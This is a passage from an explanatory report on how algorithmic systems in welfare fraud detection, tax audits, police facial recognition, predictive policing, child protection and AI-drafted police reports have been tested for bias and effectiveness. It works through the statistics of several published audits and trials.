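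Amsterdam chose to measure wrong flags as a share of the whole group, which came to 17.7% for non-Dutch and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. The city reasoned that a wrongful investigation harms people and that groups should bear this burden equally. It argued that the share of flags that are wrong measures the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. Reweighting narrowed the gap on the city's chosen measure but widened the gap in the share of flags that are wrong. When base rates differ and the model makes mistakes, groups cannot be equal on all the measures at once. But a more accurate model can reduce every kind of error for everyone, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another.

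The base rates may be wrong, since they rest on staff judgements of which applications deserved investigation. If staff were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the model was more unfair than any of these figures suggest. The base rates are also far above the 7% of people on welfare whom staff normally flagged, so the table is a poor guide to how often the model would have been wrong in daily use.

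### When the agency runs the tests

The city ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them only confusion matrices, for eight demographic splits on three datasets, before and after reweighting. The reporters could check whether these numbers were consistent. For example, 33.33% of the 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants whom the model flagged is 17.68%, which matches the published share. This kind of check catches arithmetic mistakes, but not errors in the records or a decision to leave some records out.

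The city's trouble reproducing its own results is a more concrete reason for caution. It could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. A model usually does better on cases it was trained on, so mixing the two can make it look better than it is. The city's new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions. The reporters saw no sign that anybody had altered the numbers, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports, which were not written for publication.

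The arrangement also limits what outsiders can test. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants and to women overall and still be unfair to migrant women. Totals that split applicants by one characteristic at a time cannot show this.

### Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused nearly everything reporters asked for over three years, including figures already published in its annual reports, which they had requested as an experiment. But an independent body that supervises the agency had studied one of its models in 2018, and that body released the underlying data. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how the reporters and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used the data.

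The data cover 6,129 investigations in 2017 of parents who had claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases provide an estimate of how often people in each group make mistakes, independent of the model's selections. By combining that estimate with the number of people who applied that year, 977,730, the reporters could estimate how many people with correct applications the model had not selected in each group, and from that each group's false positive rate.

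| Group, compared with its opposite | Times as likely to be selected | Times as likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 |
| Foreign background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 |
| No university degree | 3.3 | More than 3 |
| Below median income | 3.0 | More than 3 |

As in Amsterdam, comparing groups by the share of flags that were correct gave a different ranking. Flags were 1.2 times as likely to be correct for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish one, and they were also more reliable for people without a degree and people on lower incomes. Of the four groups, only women did worse on both measures. Random checks found that they made no more mistakes than men, and the model was slightly less precise for them. The finding about women is the strongest of the four because it does not depend on which definition of fairness one prefers.

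The agency had rejected its supervisor's earlier conclusion that the model failed on equal treatment, and later designed its own test. A group fails the first step only if its share of the model's selections is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. Women were 56% of the random sample. At 1.5 times the selection rate of men, they would be about 66% of the model's selections, well within these limits. A model could select about three and a half women for every man and still pass. The only group to fail was people with higher education, whose share had halved, but that group passed the second step, so the agency would have had no reason to change the model.

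The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis. It said that being selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. It would not explain why it needed an equal-treatment test if selection does no harm. The outcome data were seven years old when the reporters published in November 2024, and they could not be combined to examine groups such as women with a foreign background. Without the model, nobody could tell which inputs produced the gaps.

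The records also showed mistakes, not fraud. The agency publicly estimated that parents defraud it of 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year. It based this estimate on a random sample in which it counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating intent. Under that cut-off, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, about 6% would have.

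In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into how the welfare agency selected parents for checks. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse Reports article. The agency replied in September, and IMY then closed the case (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency has discontinued the model.

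Riksrevisionen, the Swedish National Audit Office, has since used individual records to examine other checks at the same agency. *Fastställande av SGI* (2026) concerns the income figure on which sickness benefit is based. It combines the agency's case data with data from Statistics Sweden to measure how accurate the agency's decisions were and how well its automated checks against tax records worked. This is a technical audit of ordinary data matching, where errors can affect payments just as they can with machine learning.

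### US tax audits and a random sample

The most complete analysis of this kind is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examines the IRS, where rules and risk scores are used to choose whose tax returns to check. The study analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits of individual taxpayers. It was not fully independent, because some of the researchers worked at the IRS or the Treasury, and the Treasury reviewed the results before publication to protect confidential information. But this arrangement gave the team access that no journalist has had.

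The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others in two ways. One weights each taxpayer by that probability, and the other fits a line relating audits to the probability. Using about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race appeared in voter records, they showed that the first method underestimates the gap and the second overestimates it, so the true figure lies in between. Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

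Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. To find out why, the researchers needed to know who had underpaid, including people the IRS had never suspected. They used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners checked a random sample of returns almost line by line. Random selection avoids the selective-labels problem described earlier. The researchers treated the credit claimants in that sample as the whole population, ranked them by different rules, and recorded whom each rule would have chosen if the IRS audited 1.45% of claimants, as it had in practice.

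| Rule for choosing whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The simulated rules chose Black claimants more often, much as the IRS did, when the aim was to find wrongly claimed credits, but less often when the aim was to find the most unpaid tax. Wrongly claimed children, which lead to overclaimed credits, were more common on Black claimants' returns, probably in part because the rules for claiming children are hard to apply to unmarried couples. The largest unpaid sums were owed by people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Even a perfectly accurate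 system would therefore have produced a racial gap, and its direction would have depended on what the IRS had designed the system to find. Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap, since it was larger than the difference in true overclaims would justify.

The researchers also estimated what it would cost the IRS to select audits by predicted total underpayment instead of predicted overclaims. Auditing a credit claim with substantial business income cost about $370, against $23 for other claims. The switch would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93% and the cost nearly tenfold. The average amount found would rise from about $6,000 to $10,200 per return. On those figures, the IRS would find roughly $13 more for each extra dollar spent on examiners, though it would still have to collect the money. With a fixed number of examiners, it could audit far fewer people.

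IRS commissioner Danny Werfel (2023) wrote in a letter to Congress that internal work had validated the study's general findings, and promised fewer postal audits of credit claims and two pilots of new ways to select cases. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) then found a flaw in how the IRS judged its own selections. The agency's main measure is the share of audits that change nothing, and it counts an audit as a success if the taxpayer never answers the letter. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers are more likely not to reply. If the IRS plans future audits from these results, it may keep choosing people who don't reply, whether or not they owe anything. GAO also found risk scores that differed by sex and dated from 2001. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which were still open in January 2025.

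TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a follow-up by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, reports that the IRS started 86,521 audits of credit claims in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. That would reduce the number of Black taxpayers facing an audit even if the new scoring model chose them at the same relative rate as the old one, so the drop is not evidence that selection has become fairer. Treasury's audit disparities subcommittee (2024), an advisory panel, also could not judge from the available data whether the changes would work. The IRS had done a preliminary analysis by race but thought it premature to report findings before most audits had closed. It planned to compare later results with the gap the researchers had measured, but had set no target for reducing it.

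## Accuracy tests of police facial recognition

Facial recognition is easier to test than a fraud model because a laboratory can photograph volunteers and know which pictures show the same person, whereas a welfare agency seldom knows for certain who broke the rules. The laboratory therefore has good ground truth and avoids the problem of selective labels. Its results still depend on the photographs, database and settings it chose, and police forces use different ones.

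### How a face search works

The software finds the face in an image and converts it into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this with the template of every photograph in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The photographs with the highest scores form a candidate list, with the closest match first. The user can limit the length of the list, set a threshold score for inclusion, or do both.

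Without a threshold, the software returns a full list even when the person is not in the database, and nearly everyone on a list of 200 is the wrong person. A high threshold removes most of the wrong people, but it also removes the right person if a poor image has lowered their score too far. No threshold prevents both errors, because photographs of two people who look alike can score higher than two photographs of the same person taken years apart.

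Live facial recognition compares faces on camera with those on a watchlist in the same way, and alerts an officer when a passer-by's score reaches the threshold. Each algorithm has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.64 in one product may be stricter than 0.80 in another.

Testers search for some people who are in the database and some who are not. The first set of searches measures recall. The second measures the false positive identification rate, the share of those searches that return anyone above the threshold. This rate rises as the database grows because each search compares the face with more strangers.

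### The American benchmark

Many accuracy claims rely on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Developers submit their software, which NIST runs on its own photograph collections. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes investigation from identification. Investigation tests measure how often the right person is among the top candidates, with no minimum match score, while identification tests set a minimum score. Because scores from different products are not comparable, NIST compares how many true matches each product misses at the same false positive rate. According to the trade publication Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms all miss fewer than 1% at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and people make far more mistakes on similar tasks.

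The top of NIST's facial recognition rankings changes quickly. In August 2026 the French company Idemia said it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot tests (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026). A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, climbed the rankings (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, 2026).

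NIST's rankings show a police force which software is good, but not how often its own searches will go wrong. The mugshot results come from people who stood still and faced a camera, whereas an investigator may have a blurred CCTV image. NIST scores the list of faces the software returns but not the officer's choice from it. NIST's database also differs from any force's in size and in its mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups.

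A police force may not use the version of the software that did well in tests. British police were searching their national database with Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, released in 2020, although the company was already on version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### Testing Britain's national search tool

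The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test the version of the face search software in use, and published the results in December 2025.

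The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Each had a custody-style photograph, and most of the other pictures were selfies or photographs taken with phones and ordinary cameras. The laboratory mixed the custody-style photographs with about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this database and 3,914 for people who were not.

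With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table gives the results with a threshold. The right-hand columns are false positive identification rates.

| Threshold | Right person found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
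| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds the right person in another 5.5% of searches and adds few false positives. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds the right person in only another 0.5%, while the false positive rate rises by more than ten percentage points. On these photographs, a threshold of 0.85 gives a good overall balance, with a false positive rate close to the 0.3% common in NIST comparisons. However, the rate for Black women at that threshold is already six times the average.

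At a match threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it failed to return the right person in about 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers.

The Home Office said that at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. It has refused to publish the threshold, but according to the laboratory's figures, a rate that high requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The government said the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". The main one is when the person in the image is not in the database, which must be common when police are trying to identify a stranger.

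A false match directly affects someone in the database, whom the police may then investigate, rather than the unknown person in the image. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person searched for, so a search for a Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk.

Black women clearly got false matches far more often than white women, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, and the margin of error on their 9.9% false match rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The 0.1% rate for white women at the same threshold reflects roughly one false match in 800 searches. The press reported that Black women got false matches almost 100 times as often as white women, but one more false match for a white woman would have halved that ratio.

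The test database was also much smaller than the one police use. If every additional photograph carried the same risk of a false match, a rate of 2.7% with 180,000 photographs would become about 94% with 19 million. That is an upper limit, because some faces resemble many others and most resemble very few, but the rate in police use at a given threshold is probably well above the laboratory rate.

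The difference between groups may be smaller in practice. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, 69% of the people in the six groups were white men and 1% were Black women. If the national database has a similar mix, it holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database did, but more than 400 times as many of white men. False matches would be more common for everyone than in the test, with the largest increase for white men.

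The laboratory also calculated what would happen if the mix of people searched for matched those arrest figures while the database stayed evenly mixed. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be the subject of 1% of searches but make up 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the demographic balance of candidates more than bias in the algorithm does.

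The laboratory tested only pictures that were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and warned that police may need a different threshold for images of another quality. It did not test whether officers notice when a candidate is the wrong person.

### A threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year when the government published the test, according to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative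 leads".

The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. According to the documents, the change reduced the impact of bias but had a significantly negative effect on operations.

The size of the fall is surprising, because even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches on the laboratory's photographs. Most of the lost leads may have pointed to the wrong people, in which case forces lost little and had fewer false leads to check. Or CCTV stills may score much lower than clear photographs, in which case the higher threshold removed many genuine suspects. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the police would need to follow up a sample of the lost leads and record how many were the right person.

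Pete Fussey, who has independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept the bias. On the laboratory's images, users would not have to accept it, because a threshold of 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches and kept 97.4% of the correct ones. Nobody has published the figures needed to answer the question for the images police use in practice.

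Bias in the tool was already known before 2024. After an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches, but more false positives for women than for men and different results across racial groups.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in the week before publication. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asks the Home Office for urgent clarity.

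The Home Office replied that it had already bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It added that officers review every possible match, though the inspectors later found that some did too little checking. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

The Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in live operations in early 2026 and bring it into use that year. It had also commissioned a laboratory test of Idemia's software for a new national matching service. The inspectors reported ethnic bias in November 2026, so police were probably still using the old algorithm during the inspection. The government's own summary says only that the new algorithm has no significant bias at some threshold settings, and forces have already abandoned such a setting once.

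### From laboratory to street

The National Physical Laboratory had earlier tested a different algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The tests covered live cameras, searches of stored images, and searches that an officer starts with a phone (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). According to the police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, accuracy did not differ between demographic groups in either kind of search, and the live system's differences were not statistically significant at some settings.

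These results apply only to NEC's algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a rival product.

Police forces publish counts of faces, alerts and arrests from live use. The Metropolitan Police has published a log of each deployment, with the threshold, the size of the watchlist and the number of false alerts. In the first four deployments of 2026, its cameras scanned about 61,000 faces against a watchlist of nearly 17,000 people, with a threshold of 0.64. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 33 alerts, none of them false. The alerts led to 15 arrests, and officers took no action in 14 cases.

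| Where and when | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | 962 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 173 |
| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% | 122 |

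The first row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The second row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

Police forces tend to quote false alerts per face scanned. By that measure the railway trial was as accurate as any of the others, although its only alert was wrong. The share of alerts that are false is more informative, as it was for the Cardiff football crowd. If each of the 962 London arrests followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false, which is a good result on this harder measure too.

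Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. Even if a third of the passers-by had been Black, chance would produce eight or more only about once in 300 times. The cause could be the algorithm, or it could be the watchlist, since false matches tend to fall on people who resemble those on it. The police would need to publish the make-up of the watchlist before anyone could tell these causes apart.

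### The railway trial

British Transport Police, which covers the railways, began its trial on February 11, 2026. It used the NEC algorithm that the laboratory had tested and cited the laboratory's report on its page about the trial. According to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026), six months of scanning cost about £320,000 and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the system.

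The force said in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) that it had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people and had limited the watchlist to people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Officers made 13 arrests during the deployments, but the force does not attribute them to the technology. It also said crime fell during the operations because of the wider policing and the larger number of officers present.

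Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the absence of matches. At the rate of the Croydon pilot, half a million faces would have led to more than 180 arrests. Perhaps few people on the watchlist passed the cameras, or perhaps the threshold was too high for the software to recognise them in a moving crowd. The force could find out by adding some of its own officers to the watchlist and having them walk through the station, because it would then know how many alerts to expect. The force extended the trial to November and moved into Underground stations, beginning with Victoria on August 11, according to British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

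### Western Australia

Police in Western Australia deployed live facial recognition 100 times at 43 places, using cameras on or near a marked police vehicle. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 292 alerts, of which 9 were wrong. The police give the error rate as 0.00065% of faces scanned and call this a high level of accuracy. The wrong alerts were 3.1% of all alerts, which is still low.

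The results depended heavily on who was on the watchlist. Officers identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, equal to half the number of alerts. The police count those contacts separately from the 122 arrests, so a force that listed only wanted people would get far fewer alerts from the same crowd.

Alert rates also varied by location. The three deployments at the Perth Royal Show accounted for 16% of all the faces scanned but only 5% of the alerts, and led to three arrests. A similar difference between crowds may explain part of the result in London's stations.

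The Western Australian police cite the British laboratory's test and NIST's evaluation as evidence that the technology is accurate. Neither the tests nor the trial figures show how many people on the Australian list walked past the cameras unnoticed. The police plan an internal evaluation of the system's performance and its effect on the community. The state's privacy regulator, OIC WA (2026), welcomed the police's work on privacy but pointed out that scanning a face counts as collecting sensitive personal information even if the police hold it only briefly. By that standard, the police collected such information roughly 4,700 times for each alert.

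## Trials and comparison studies of what the systems change

Police publish arrest counts for live facial recognition, but these do not show how many of the people arrested would have been caught anyway. To measure what a system changes, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it.

An accurate system may change nothing because staff already know what it reports, as when residents have called 911 about the same gunshots. Staff may also ignore the output, lack the time to act on it, or act on it in ways that don't help.

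### Estimating what would have happened anyway

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery which cases, staff or places get the system, as with the loan officers described earlier. If those with the system later differ from those without it by more than chance would explain, the system probably caused the difference.

Departments usually install sensors where violence is worst, rather than at random, and violence in an area chosen at its worst moment tends to fall anyway. A before-and-after comparison would count that fall as an effect of the sensors, so researchers also look at similar areas without them. Suppose shootings fall from 200 to 150 a year in a covered district and from 120 to 96 in an uncovered one. The uncovered district had a 20% drop, so the covered one would probably have had 160 shootings without sensors. The estimated effect is 10 fewer shootings a year, not 50.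 This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both districts would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Every estimate also has a margin of error. If the range within that margin includes zero, the study has not shown an effect, but a small study can easily miss an effect large enough to matter.

### Forecast maps in Shreveport

In 2012 police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of predictive policing, which the research institute RAND evaluated two years later. The department paired six similar districts and chose one from each pair by lottery. In the chosen districts, officers on overtime patrolled blocks 400 feet across where a statistical model predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month. Officers in the other districts also worked overtime, but went where crimes had recently clustered, so the trial compared the forecasts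 with ordinary crime maps.

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts. The trial was too small to settle the question, because even if the forecasts were useless, the forecast district would do better in all three pairs about one time in eight. The hours police put into the trial each month also fell by more than 60% as it went on. Commanders never held the monthly meetings at which they were supposed to agree on a common strategy.

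In the first four months, property crime fell 35% in two of the three forecast districts compared with their controls, a statistically significant difference. Officers there questioned people they stopped for minor offences about recent property crimes, and interviewed neighbours after new ones. In the third forecast district, officers patrolled between calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy, and crime did not change significantly. That district devoted 1,172 officer hours to the project, while the other two averaged 2,031. All three used the same type of map, so the policing may explain the difference. But RAND found the 35% fall in an exploratory analysis of part of the data, and it did not last.

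The forecasts may have added little to what officers already knew. The blocks the model marked changed so little that analysts needed to re-run it only once a month. RAND recommended another trial in which both groups would receive identical patrols. Some police departments, including Plainfield's, have since dropped forecasting software.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 Chicago's police compiled a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom they estimated to be at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for preventive action. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and the city's homicides with their earlier trend. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were more likely to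 be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used the list to find suspects.

The comparison could have hidden a benefit. If the police listed the people in greatest danger, the unlisted people were probably safer to begin with, and matching on recorded characteristics may not have removed the difference. Shootings are also rare even among high-risk people, so a change would be hard to detect in a group of 426.

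Later versions of the list were longer. In 2016 the police said it contained more than 1,000 people and that three-quarters of that year's shooting victims were on it, according to a commentary in the AI Incident Database (2016). Nobody had independently verified this, and violence in the city was rising sharply. Even if the police were right, identifying likely victims did not protect them, and the 2016 evaluation found it unclear how officers should use the predictions. Chicago stopped using the list in November 2019.

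### Risk scores in child protection

Trials in child protection have found benefits. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one that ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, a team of about six workers decides whether to send an investigator. For randomly chosen families only, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years.

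The score summarised family records that workers could look up themselves, and it ignored the new allegation. It was only moderately accurate. The model would rank a child whom the agency later removed from home as higher risk than one it did not remove about 76% of the time.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records and measured visits starting 30 days after the referral. The 95% ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

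| Hospital outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visits per child | 0.210 | −0.060 | −0.107 to −0.013 |
| Urgent visits per child | 0.660 | −0.10 | −0.21 to +0.01 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.168 | −0.020 | −0.063 to +0.023 |
| Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment, per child | 0.013 | −0.001 | −0.010 to +0.007 |
| Children with the worst 1% of harm scores | 1.6% | −1.1 points | −1.8 to −0.4 points |

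Injury visits fell by 29%, but the true reduction could be between about 6% and 51%. The most direct measure, maltreatment recorded by doctors, was too rare to show an effect. The evidence is still fairly strong because it comes from hospitals, which had no part in the agency's decisions. The score also made no difference to visits for cancer or Covid, which it should not affect.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the trial's results. Grimon and Mills had not specified in advance that they would analyse hospital outcomes only for the 3,431 children referred in the first year, though the main results held for the whole sample. Workers knew when a score was missing and may have discussed those cases differently. The trial was also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer.

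The total number of investigations stayed the same, and workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score freed them to focus more on the new allegation and on every child in the family. They also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no measurable increase in harm. This finding is less certain than the overall result because only about 170 of the children (3.6%) were recorded as Black.

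The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimated its benefit at $5 million by assuming that having about 20 fewer children in the worst 1% meant 20 cases of maltreatment prevented, each with a lifetime cost of $250,000. That is generous, but at the same cost per case, the tool would pay for itself by preventing two cases.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a later trial in another American county, Northampton, that also found benefits. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in a system where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. Later reports are weaker evidence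 than injuries because they depend on somebody noticing and calling, and people may make fewer reports about parents whose child is in foster care. Staff in Northampton intervened more with high-scoring children, whereas staff in Colorado did not.

### AI-drafted police reports

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that uses a language model to draft reports from the cameras' audio. Axon's advertising cited a figure from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said the program cut writing time by 82%.

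In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested whether Draft One changed how long patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, took to write reports. They randomly assigned 42 of 85 officers to use Draft One, while the other 43 wrote reports as usual. They then used the records system to time 755 reports from opening to submission.

Reports took an average of 30 minutes less with Draft One, but the margin of error ran from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. Axon's figure of an 82% saving would be about 91 minutes, so this result alone cannot rule it out. The estimate was very imprecise because a few reports had extremely long recorded times. The researchers had chosen their sample size assuming that report times had a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but the actual figure was more than ten times as large.

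Their other analyses are more informative. When the longest 5% of reports were excluded, officers using Draft One took about 3 minutes longer on reports that normally took 47 minutes, with a margin of error from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it rules out a time saving of 82%, or even 10%, on ordinary reports.

Much of the work on a police report is entering data on people and property, which Draft One did not do. Officers also had to check and correct the drafts. Still, 48% of those who used the program said in a survey that it had saved them time. Barter, a lieutenant in the department, said in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that writing with the tool takes less thought, which feels like saving time. This is a good reason to distrust figures based on officers' own estimates, and Adams thinks the 82% came from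 such estimates. Axon replied that its figures come from many agencies and that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each. Given the Manchester results, a saving that large on typical reports is unlikely, at least in that department.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the program after a three-month trial. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, the department's deputy chief said they had not found significant time savings, because officers spent time reviewing the drafts.

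In a British pilot, Hertfordshire police used an AI tool to turn video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that the tool added 18.5 minutes of work per incident. Some early drafts contained invented details, including details about the weather and a suspect's history of violence. The pilot was not a randomised trial, and the developers had a new version ready by the time the evaluation appeared.

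Vendors also say that AI improves the quality of reports. In a later experiment by Adams et al., 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports from the Manchester trial without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. Overall quality did not differ significantly, and the supervisors approved about 22% of both the AI reports and the others at first reading. They rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, but this result is only suggestive, because its p-value was 0.038 and the study tested six qualities, which gave it a good chance of finding one such difference by luck. The supervisors also could not check the reports against the events, so they were judging how accurate a report seemed.

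Software that reviews body-camera footage has had better results. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials in large American departments, where a program checked how officers spoke to the public. In a department under a court-supervised reform agreement, officers behaved unprofessionally less often. In a department without outside supervision, they had more interactions that the researchers classed as highly professional. Officers may speak more politely because they know a program is checking the footage, so the tool could have this effect without any further decision by staff.

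### Gunshot detection and violence

Gunshot detectors have had more comparison studies than most police technology. Chicago installed its sensors one district at a time, so researchers could compare changes in newly covered districts with changes in others. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) examined 11 phases of the rollout. It compared each covered district with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other districts that had followed the same trend before the sensors arrived. The sensors had no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other serious gun crimes or calls reporting shots, but police recovered more guns.

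Two studies of Detroit gave less consistent results. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* compared areas that received sensors in March 2021 with areas that did not get them until October 2022. The comparison is sensible because the police considered both groups violent enough to need the system. Violent crime fell by 6.5% more in the first group, but non-violent crime rose by 8.5%. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual, so either could be chance.

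The other Detroit study, a 2026 working paper by Dawson Kinsman and colleagues, found no effect on arrests for homicides or non-fatal shootings. The University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a briefing that urges the city to drop the system, reports that only two of nearly 6,000 alerts led to an arrest. The briefing also says that a 2021 St. Louis study by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn found mixed effects on response times and no increase in arrests.

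In a research review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, VerBruggen (2025) found that most studies detect no clear fall in crime but have wide margins of error, so small benefits remain possible. He argues that a modest effect could still justify the cost.

### Response times and other emergencies

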